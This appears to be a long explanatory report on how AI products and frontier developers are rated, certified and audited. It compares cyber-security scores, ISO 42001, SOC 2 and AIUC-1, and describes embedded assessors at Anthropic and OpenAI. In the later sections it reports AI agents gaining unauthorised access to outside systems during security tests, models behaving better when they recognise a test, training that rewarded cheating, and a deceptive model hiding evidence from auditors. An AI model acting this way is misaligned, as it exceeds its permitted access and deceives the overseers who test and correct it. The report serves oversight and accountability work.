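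*Scoring the Unscorables*, a later paper by three of the same authors (Sarabi, Karir and Liu), tests a different method, based on the software on an organisation's website. A model trained and tested on a general list of incidents ranked a victim above a non-victim in 92 percent of pairs. When the model was tested on a list of ransomware attacks, this fell to 79 percent. On the Gini scale used for credit ratings, the drop is from about 0.85 to 0.59. A score that predicts one kind of incident well may be much worse at predicting another. One of the three authors also works for a risk-scoring company, SignetRisk Analytics.

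The raters' own scores have had similar tests. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight scores at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 with incidents that its clients later reported to their insurers. The study covered 12,000 organisations over almost 16,000 company-years. The incident rate was 2.35 percent, which implies roughly 375 incidents. SecurityScorecard (2024) tested its scores by comparing 16,583 breached organisations with an equal number of unbreached ones, chosen to have a similar range of sizes.

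| Bitsight score | Incident rate compared with the top band | SecurityScorecard grade | Breach likelihood compared with grade A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 | A | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 | B | 2.9 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 | C | 5.4 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | D | 9.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | F | 13.8 |

The larger ratios on the right don't show that SecurityScorecard's grades are better, because the two tests used different incidents and different bands. SecurityScorecard also chooses its weights by their correlation with breaches. If it used some of the same breaches to choose the weights and to test the grades, its ratios would be too high.

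The Marsh McLennan study is more convincing, because Bitsight never saw the incident data and could not tune its scores to them. Clients also have a financial reason to tell their insurer about incidents, even those they would rather keep out of the news. Both companies have a commercial interest, though, since Bitsight sells the scores and Marsh McLennan arranges cyber insurance. Four types of evidence, including how quickly companies fixed vulnerabilities, correlated more closely with incidents than the overall score did, because Bitsight had given them too little weight.

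Company size also strongly predicts incidents. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, a joint study by SecurityScorecard and Marsh McLennan, reports that 1.6 percent of companies with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9 percent of those with revenue above $1 billion. That sixfold difference is larger than the gap between Bitsight's top and bottom bands. An insurer that knows a company's revenue therefore already knows a good deal about its risk, so a score is useful to the extent that it adds to that knowledge.

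Together, these studies are good evidence that outside observation can identify companies with a higher risk of a breach. They are weaker evidence of how much higher the risk is, because most of the people who measured it had a commercial interest in the result.

### Complaints and the 2017 principles

Companies began receiving scores they hadn't asked for, sometimes from raters they had never dealt with. An article in SecurityWeek describes complaints that the scores were a "black box" because raters collected data, sometimes without a company's knowledge, and fed it into a secret formula. A company couldn't easily tell whether its own mistakes or somebody else's had caused a low score.

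Even careful researchers can attribute computers to the wrong organisation. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues traced the site to Linode, a cloud company that hosted many other organisations. They couldn't separate the city's computers from the rest, so they treated Linode's whole network as the victim. Such errors may be tolerable in a statistical study, where they partly average out, but a supplier could lose a contract because of a single error.

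Raters can also miss protections inside a company's network. A server may look vulnerable from the internet even though another layer of security makes it hard to exploit. Sohval acknowledges that SecurityScorecard's score will probably be too low in such cases, unless the company sends evidence to correct it. JD Supra also reported a worry that publishing a low score could attract hackers.

In June 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce and about forty companies responded with a set of principles, reproduced in *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022). Under these principles, raters should explain their methods and let any organisation see its own rating and the data that change it. Any organisation, customer or not, should be able to challenge its rating, and the rater should mark it as disputed until the matter is settled. Raters should test their methods against past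 results, give notice before changing them and prevent commercial deals from directly affecting scores. They should also keep individual ratings and sensitive details out of public view.

The Chamber's Beauchesne says the principles were modeled on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on consumer credit reports. The principles are voluntary, however, and raters judge disputes about their own work. At Bitsight, an internal board hears appeals. Supporters of the principles include Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and companies they rate, such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

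The principles have probably made the scores easier to understand. Bitsight now publishes its weights and previews changes, and it released the 2026 version to customers about three months before using it. But some results were still unintuitive. Because Bitsight ranks companies against each other, a company's score could fall even when nobody had found anything new wrong with it, until Bitsight stopped such drops in 2025.

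### What AI raters can borrow

The 2017 principles also suit AI ratings, except for the restriction on who can see a grade. A developer should be able to see the evidence behind its grade, correct mistakes and learn of a new rating method before it takes effect. But most AI ratings are public, and they would lose much of their value if only paying customers could read them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the grade and withhold working attack instructions until the developer has had time to fix the weakness.

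AI raters could also copy the practice of letting evidence expire at different speeds. Bitsight keeps counting past infections because a company's security habits change slowly. A developer's habits, such as releasing models before finishing the tests, probably change slowly too, but its models can change overnight. If a developer replaces a model that leaked private data, the leak should still count against the developer for some time, but against the new model only if tests show that the weakness remains.

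Scanning from outside is less useful for AI than for cyber-security. Anyone who checks can see an open port, but a model's weakness may appear only after a particular sequence of messages. Finding it takes active attacks, which cost more than a scan and may break the developer's terms of use. A rater also may not know which model a vendor's product uses, or when the vendor last changed it, whereas it usually knows who runs a public endpoint.

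Bitsight's percentile rankings don't suit AI developers either. They work because Bitsight compares hundreds of thousands of organisations, whereas a ranking of nine frontier developers can't show whether the group as a whole is strong or weak. Rankings also hide changes that affect everyone. When a new type of malware spreads, Bitsight deliberately keeps the distribution of scores steady, reasoning that companies' own security hasn't become worse. If a new attack worked on every AI model, the bank would want every grade to fall.

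AI ratings differ most from cyber-security scores in the data available to test them. SecurityScorecard could use data on 16,583 breaches, and Marsh McLennan could use its clients' reports to insurers. AI raters have no comparable data, though insurers that cover AI agents could start collecting it if their policies defined an incident consistently.

### Comparing incident counts

Counting incidents fairly would be difficult even with better records. Suppose one developer reports ten serious incidents in a year and another reports three. The first looks more than three times as bad. But if people used the first developer's system a billion times and the second's 50 million times, the rates are:

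10 / 1,000 million = 0.01 incidents per million uses

3 / 50 million = 0.06 incidents per million uses

The developer with more incidents has one sixth the incident rate of the second developer. Despite the small numbers, chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If the two systems were equally safe, the second developer would have three or more of the 13 incidents only about 2 percent of the time.

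An incident rate is fairer than a count, but it depends on what people use the system for. A request for a joke gives a system less opportunity to do harm than a request to move money, so a developer whose customers mostly want jokes will have a low rate without being especially careful. Ideally, a rater would compare rates for the same task, such as refunds. It would also check whether incidents rise in proportion to use, since SecurityScorecard found that security problems don't rise in proportion to a company's size.

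Differences in reporting create a more serious bias. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one finds and publishes half of them while the other publishes 5 percent, the more open developer will appear ten times as dangerous. Reporting rates are very uncertain even for data breaches, which companies often have a legal duty to disclose. Sohval reports estimates that 60 to 89 percent of breaches go unreported. If one company reported 40 percent of its breaches and another reported 11 percent, the same published number would mean the second company had almost four times as many breaches. A rater that simply deducts marks for each published incident gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly and publish less.

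One remedy is to grade reporting separately, giving credit to developers that publish incidents, explain how they found them and state how many uses their reports cover. Readers could then largely discount a low incident count from a developer with a poor reporting grade.

A rater can also estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose the bank's complaint records contain 40 incidents involving its agent, the vendor's logs contain 30, and 12 appear on both. The vendor found 12 of the bank's 40, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.3, or 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 incidents are missing from both. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice, serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, so the true total is probably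 above 100.

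## Certification audits of AI products

An auditor has access to the vendor's records, and so can check things that an outside rater can't see, such as who at the vendor is allowed to change an AI agent's instructions and whether anyone reviews the refunds it makes. A bank that asks its vendor for this kind of evidence will probably receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 certificate or some combination. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, SOC 2 covers its controls over security and related matters, and AIUC-1 covers a particular agent.

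### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in late 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to decide which AI risks to accept and to check that its staff follow those decisions. A certificate states that the organisation's system meets the standard and is in use.

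To certify the bank's vendor, an auditor might read the vendor's assessment of the risk of mistaken refunds, confirm that a named manager approved it, and check that the vendor carried out its planned internal audits. But the vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It could decide that one mistaken refund in 200 is tolerable, record its reasons, track the rate and pass, while a vendor with a safer agent but no records would fail. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against several AI standards, writes that ISO 42001 doesn't measure whether an agent's safeguards work.

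The certificate may also belong to a different company from the one that worries the bank. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, the standard is for any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. The developer of the underlying model, the vendor and the bank could each hold a certificate, and the developer's would not show how the vendor handles refunds.

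A certificate lasts three years, with shorter "surveillance" audits about once a year, according to StartISO's training course *Module 5*. Three years would be far too long for a test result, but it is more reasonable for a management system, because a good one includes a routine for checking each new model before release.

A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces some of these rules in the checklist it uses to examine certifiers, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not sell a client company-specific advice, and before the audit it may review only the scope and the client's readiness. Without these limits, an auditor could help design the vendor's refund controls and then judge its own work.

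National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which does this in the United States, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation to the audit firm Schellman in September 2024. The process took eight months, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*.

### Why two clean SOC 2 reports can differ

SOC 2 is older and isn't specific to AI. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*, a Type I report assesses controls at a single date, and a Type II report assesses how well they worked over a period, typically several months.

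Suppose the vendor requires a manager to approve any refund above $200. A Type I report dated June 30 could confirm that this rule was suitably designed and in place that day. A Type II report for January to June would also describe what the auditor found when checking a sample of these refunds from those months.

The Type II report is much stronger evidence, but a small sample can easily miss occasional lapses. If 5 percent of large refunds went out without approval, an auditor who checked 25 of them at random would have a 28 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

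Two vendors can both receive a clean opinion although their auditors tested quite different things. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include the other four subjects. It also decides which system the report covers and which controls it will use to meet the criteria. The auditor then tests those controls. Here is how this might look for two of the bank's candidates:

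| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| System examined | The AI agent and its refund tool | The cloud platform that hosts the agent |
| Subjects covered | Security, confidentiality, processing integrity | Security |
| A control the auditor tested | A second engineer approves every change to the agent's instructions | Staff need a password and a phone code to log in |
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |

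Neither vendor has misled anyone. Vendor B's report may be good evidence that its servers are hard to break into, but it omits processing integrity, the subject closest to the bank's worry about refunds. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation.

Even Vendor A's report doesn't show whether a fraudster can talk the agent into paying out, because the second engineer may approve an instruction that is easy to exploit. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a security executive notes that attacks such as prompt injection fall outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA has proposed updates to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

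### Taking the bank's agent through AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Gallin, 2025). Its audits test the AI agent and review the paperwork. The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls.

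The vendor first defines what it wants to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor has a good deal of freedom. It might submit the agent that answers questions in a chat window and leave out the voice version or the one that can pay refunds. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a vendor that mainly wants a badge for its website has a reason to start with the one that is easiest to certify.

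AIUC then compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fix any gaps. For example, AIUC might find that the $200 refund limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. The vendor could then move the limit into the payment software.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent to test for invented answers, data leaks, harmful replies and unsafe tool calls, such as refunding the wrong person. Schellman (2026) says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The number seems to vary by product or counting method. KPMG (2026) reports "more than 900 technical tests" for the certificate it received in August for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's own staff about their expertise.

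A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. This is a good result, but the agent may still have had less serious failures. Even if it had passed all 900 tests, and the tests had been independent and evenly divided among four kinds of risk, the true failure rate for any one kind could still be about 1.3 percent, because each would have had only 225 tests.

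Before the final report, the vendor can fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal. Customers benefit from the fixes, but the final result becomes harder to interpret. Suppose 12 of 1,000 attacks make the agent reveal an account balance, and the vendor adds a filter that blocks those 12 messages. If AIUC repeats the attacks, the agent will pass them all, though slightly reworded versions of the 12 may still work. AIUC can tell whether the vendor has fixed the underlying weakness only by trying new attacks.

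An audit firm also reviews the evidence, which according to Sensiba includes the code, settings and logs of the product in actual use. The auditor could therefore confirm that the payment software enforces the refund limit. However, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society, and advises buyers to check what testing was done.

AIUC issues a certificate if the audit is successful. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents that holds the certificate, describes the terms in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*, which draws on AIUC's own pages. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, and the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The guide doesn't give a failure rate at which a vendor would lose its certificate. The bank should ask for one, because without such a limit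 a vendor could keep its certificate even if its agent failed the tests.

### Who does what, and who approves the auditors

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The AICPA | AIUC |
| Who examines the company | A certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the evidence |
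| Who issues the result | The certification body | The accounting firm | AIUC |
| Who approves the examiner | A national accreditation body such as ANAB | State licensing boards | AIUC |

AIUC has an unusually large role in its own scheme. It also sells insurance for AI agents. Its founders say this gives it a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

AIUC's help with closing gaps is harder to defend, because AIUC advises a vendor on its policies and safeguards and then decides whether the vendor passes. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 could hardly do the same, because the rules against company-specific consultancy are meant to prevent it. Using a separate audit firm reduces this conflict of interest. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant, although its announcement of the partnership almost three months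 earlier had listed "certification guidance" among its tasks.

AIUC itself approves these audit firms for AIUC-1, as Zeltser also found, but descriptions of the firms can give the impression that a national body has approved them. Schellman calls itself the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1 in the headline of its announcement but uses "authorized" in the text, which is more accurate. Schellman's accreditation from ANAB is for ISO 42001, and so is Sensiba's. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from the British standards body, advertises accreditation from American, Dutch and British authorities, also for ISO 42001.

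Sensiba has only provisional approval from AIUC until it completes a witness audit, in which an assessor observes the firm at work. This is a sensible test of competence, and accreditation bodies use it too. But ANAB doesn't earn anything from the certificates that its accredited firms issue, whereas AIUC's business depends on AIUC-1 being popular.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

On October 19, 2026, AIUC and the more established AICPA announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing examinations for AI agents. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch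 in early 2027.

A combined examination could cover parts of a system that separate audits leave out and buyers easily miss. For example, a vendor's SOC 2 report may cover its servers and its AIUC-1 certificate may cover the chat agent, but neither covers the connection between the agent and the payment system. If the new offering requires one description of the whole system, the bank will find such omissions more easily.

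The bank should also check whether an accountant's opinion covers the attack tests. An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report takes professional responsibility for its conclusion. If AIUC keeps running the tests, the accountant might take responsibility for those results too, or might only attach them to the report. Attaching them would make the tests look more credible without any additional checking.

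### Reading the report

A vendor's sales team will usually show the bank a badge, but the badge leaves out most of what the bank needs to know. Fin advises buyers to ask for the full report.

The scope should name the agent, its tools, the model it runs on and the data it can reach. Zeltser warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the customer will use. If the bank is buying an agent that pays refunds, a report on one that only looks up balances is of limited use. For AIUC-1, the bank also needs to know which version of the standard the audit used, because AIUC revises it every quarter and a certificate near the end of its one-year term may predate several revisions.

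Exclusions can be harder to spot. A SOC 2 report may leave out the vendor's suppliers, including the developer of the language model and the cloud company that stores the transcripts. It may also assume that the customer runs certain controls, such as promptly removing the accounts of employees who leave. If the bank forgets to do this and a former employee uses an old account to read customers' messages, the vendor's controls may still all have worked as described.

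A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, meaning cases where a control didn't work. The auditor can still give a clean opinion after finding exceptions if other controls make up for them. Suppose 2 of the 25 large refunds tested lacked a manager's approval. That is 8 percent of the sample, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. The auditor may reasonably consider this minor for the vendor as a whole, but a bank that is about to let the agent pay refunds from the bank's own accounts may disagree.

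Finally, the bank should compare the report's dates with the product's history. If a Type II report covers January to June and the vendor switched to a new model in August, the auditor never examined the controls with that model in place. Vendors sometimes write a "bridge letter" to cover such a gap, stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't vouch for it. For an AIUC-1 certificate, the bank can ask for the latest quarterly test results and check which model AIUC tested.

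## Audits inside frontier AI companies

The vendor can show an auditor its refund settings, but it probably doesn't know how the developer trained the language model inside its agent. The developer knows this and has records of failed tests and incidents that never became public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outside specialists examine some of this evidence inside the companies.

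### Why auditors want non-public evidence

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, so the model could cause serious harm before any outsider tests it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

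Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, gives a recent example of a problem that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The problem arose much earlier in development, before there was a final version to test.

Logs of internal use can show auditors what an unreleased model did when engineers gave it access to the company's code. Training records may reveal that the developer accidentally rewarded a model for cheating. Minutes and messages about a release can show whether the person who approved it knew about a failed test. Information security also matters, even if a model behaves perfectly, because a thief who copies the model can remove its safeguards.

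Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, but much depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 10 of a developer's 200 researchers know that a manager skipped a required test. An auditor who interviews 15 of the 200 at random has about a 55 percent chance of reaching at least one of those 10, but the chance may be zero if the manager picks the 15.

Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported in July 2026 three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481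 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

An auditor reading transcripts at random would have been very unlikely to find these incidents. If each of the four appeared in only one of the 481 million transcripts, an auditor who read 100,000 would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore need tools to search the records, and they need to know that the developer has given them all of the records.

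### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the developer's word.

| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Some non-public information | Much of the information the company supplies | How the system behaves, if that information is right |
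| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | How well the company manages its risks, without ruling out deception |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, partly through methods still to be developed | Few assumptions | The same as AAL-2, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Enough to check the company's honesty | As little as possible | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important |

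Audits tend to take longer and cost more at the higher levels, because the auditor checks more claims directly. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

One obstacle is proving that a developer's records are complete. If a developer hands over the records of 40 training runs, an auditor can examine all 40, but to rule out deception it must also establish that there was no 41st run on rented computers and that nobody edited the logs. That might require independent records of what the company's chips were doing, or logs that staff can't alter without leaving a trace. The auditor would also need a way to search very sensitive data without making it easier to steal. Brundage and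 colleagues call for research on such methods, followed by pilot audits at the leading companies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why. METR has reviewed several of them using unpublished material.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about the model's usefulness in practice. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence,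 including its own tests of the model.

The August report covered misalignment, which means AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

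In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

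METR agreed with Anthropic, but that alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, the conclusion may not hold for its successor. The reviewers' doubts about monitoring are more likely to remain relevant.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't check its claims against the underlying logs. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. But the veto still makes a series of favourable reviews less reassuring, because an unfavourable one might never have been published.

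The October review seems to fit AAL-1 at best on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, because the reviewers relied on a single document written by the company. This is an unofficial interpretation.

### METR's assessment of AI-assisted research

METR gathered much more evidence for a separate study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI speeds up this research, models' abilities may grow faster than the company can test them and improve its safeguards.

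According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gave the study the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, data on computing power and staffing, and test results for released and unreleased models. METR also saw internal forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

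METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower figure are that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do, and that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

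METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the effects are additive, the pace without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times.

Readers can examine the calculations based on the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

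METR's review leaves readers better off than if they had only Anthropic's word, because people outside the company have looked at the evidence and published a conclusion. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, and the public can't tell how likely that is.

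Inside access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of its August report said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly have exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, and an outsider with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

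The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the larger study. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

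The study of AI-assisted research seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, although this too is an interpretation. METR had the interviews and varied internal data that AAL-2 calls for, but it studied one question instead of company-wide risks and depended on data that Anthropic supplied.

### The terms for embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months, usually with the company's equipment. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

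| Assessor and developer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access for six people, including internal tools | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with possible redactions |
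| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of saved model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with possible redactions and no results for internal-only models |
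| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training by studying models' internal workings | Model internals | Some findings, although the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms for METR are broader than any of OpenAI's and improve on those of METR's October review, when Anthropic still had a veto. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't block the new team's publications. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The November study only partly tests the new arrangement, because about nine of its eleven weeks came before the announcement.

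OpenAI's assessors don't have the access that Sam Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, does not have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A narrow scope need not be a serious weakness if the question is a good one. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. A narrow scope becomes a problem when the people who know about a risk work outside it.

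Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This would probably deter employees from raising concerns about a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

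Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if an engineer told the assessors that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, they could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if they found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, they could say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits their conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also keeps accurate information from the public when OpenAI won't confirm it and the assessors can't access the records.

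OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Without them, readers could mistake a gap in a report for the absence of a problem. Transluce will likewise publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

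The most serious restriction may be that Transluce can't publish what it learns about internal-only models. It will have access to at least one, and the use of unreleased models is one of the main reasons for working inside a developer. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee may act on a bad result for an internal-only model, but customers and regulators won't learn of that result from Transluce's public report.

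OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before they become public. A delay makes sense when a report describes a way to evade a safeguard still in use, but less so when it finds that managers ignored company policy, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. A delay could also keep an unfavourable finding from the public until after a release, so a fixed time limit would be better than negotiating the delay for each report.

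### Secrecy, security and cost

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence from the public because criminals could use details of its safeguards and competitors could use information about its training and computing power. Both concerns are reasonable, and the second is partly about safety, because information that speeds up one developer puts pressure on the others. But a company could use the same argument to withhold embarrassing facts that wouldn't help anyone build a better model, and outsiders can't easily distinguish those facts from competitively sensitive information.

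Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For example, two members of a six-person team might read documents about the company's training methods on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. They could then tell their colleagues, without repeating the details, whether the documents support the company's claim. But the other four couldn't check that judgement.

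Another proposal is to have an AI system summarise or analyse data that is too sensitive for any auditor to see. This would work best for routine questions, such as how often staff overrode a warning. The model under investigation would be a poor choice for this task, since a deceptive model might leave out evidence against itself.

Auditors can also give different readers different versions of a report. A company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full text, while the bank and the public would receive a redacted one. The redacted version would be more useful to the public if a regulator confirmed that the redactions didn't hide a serious problem.

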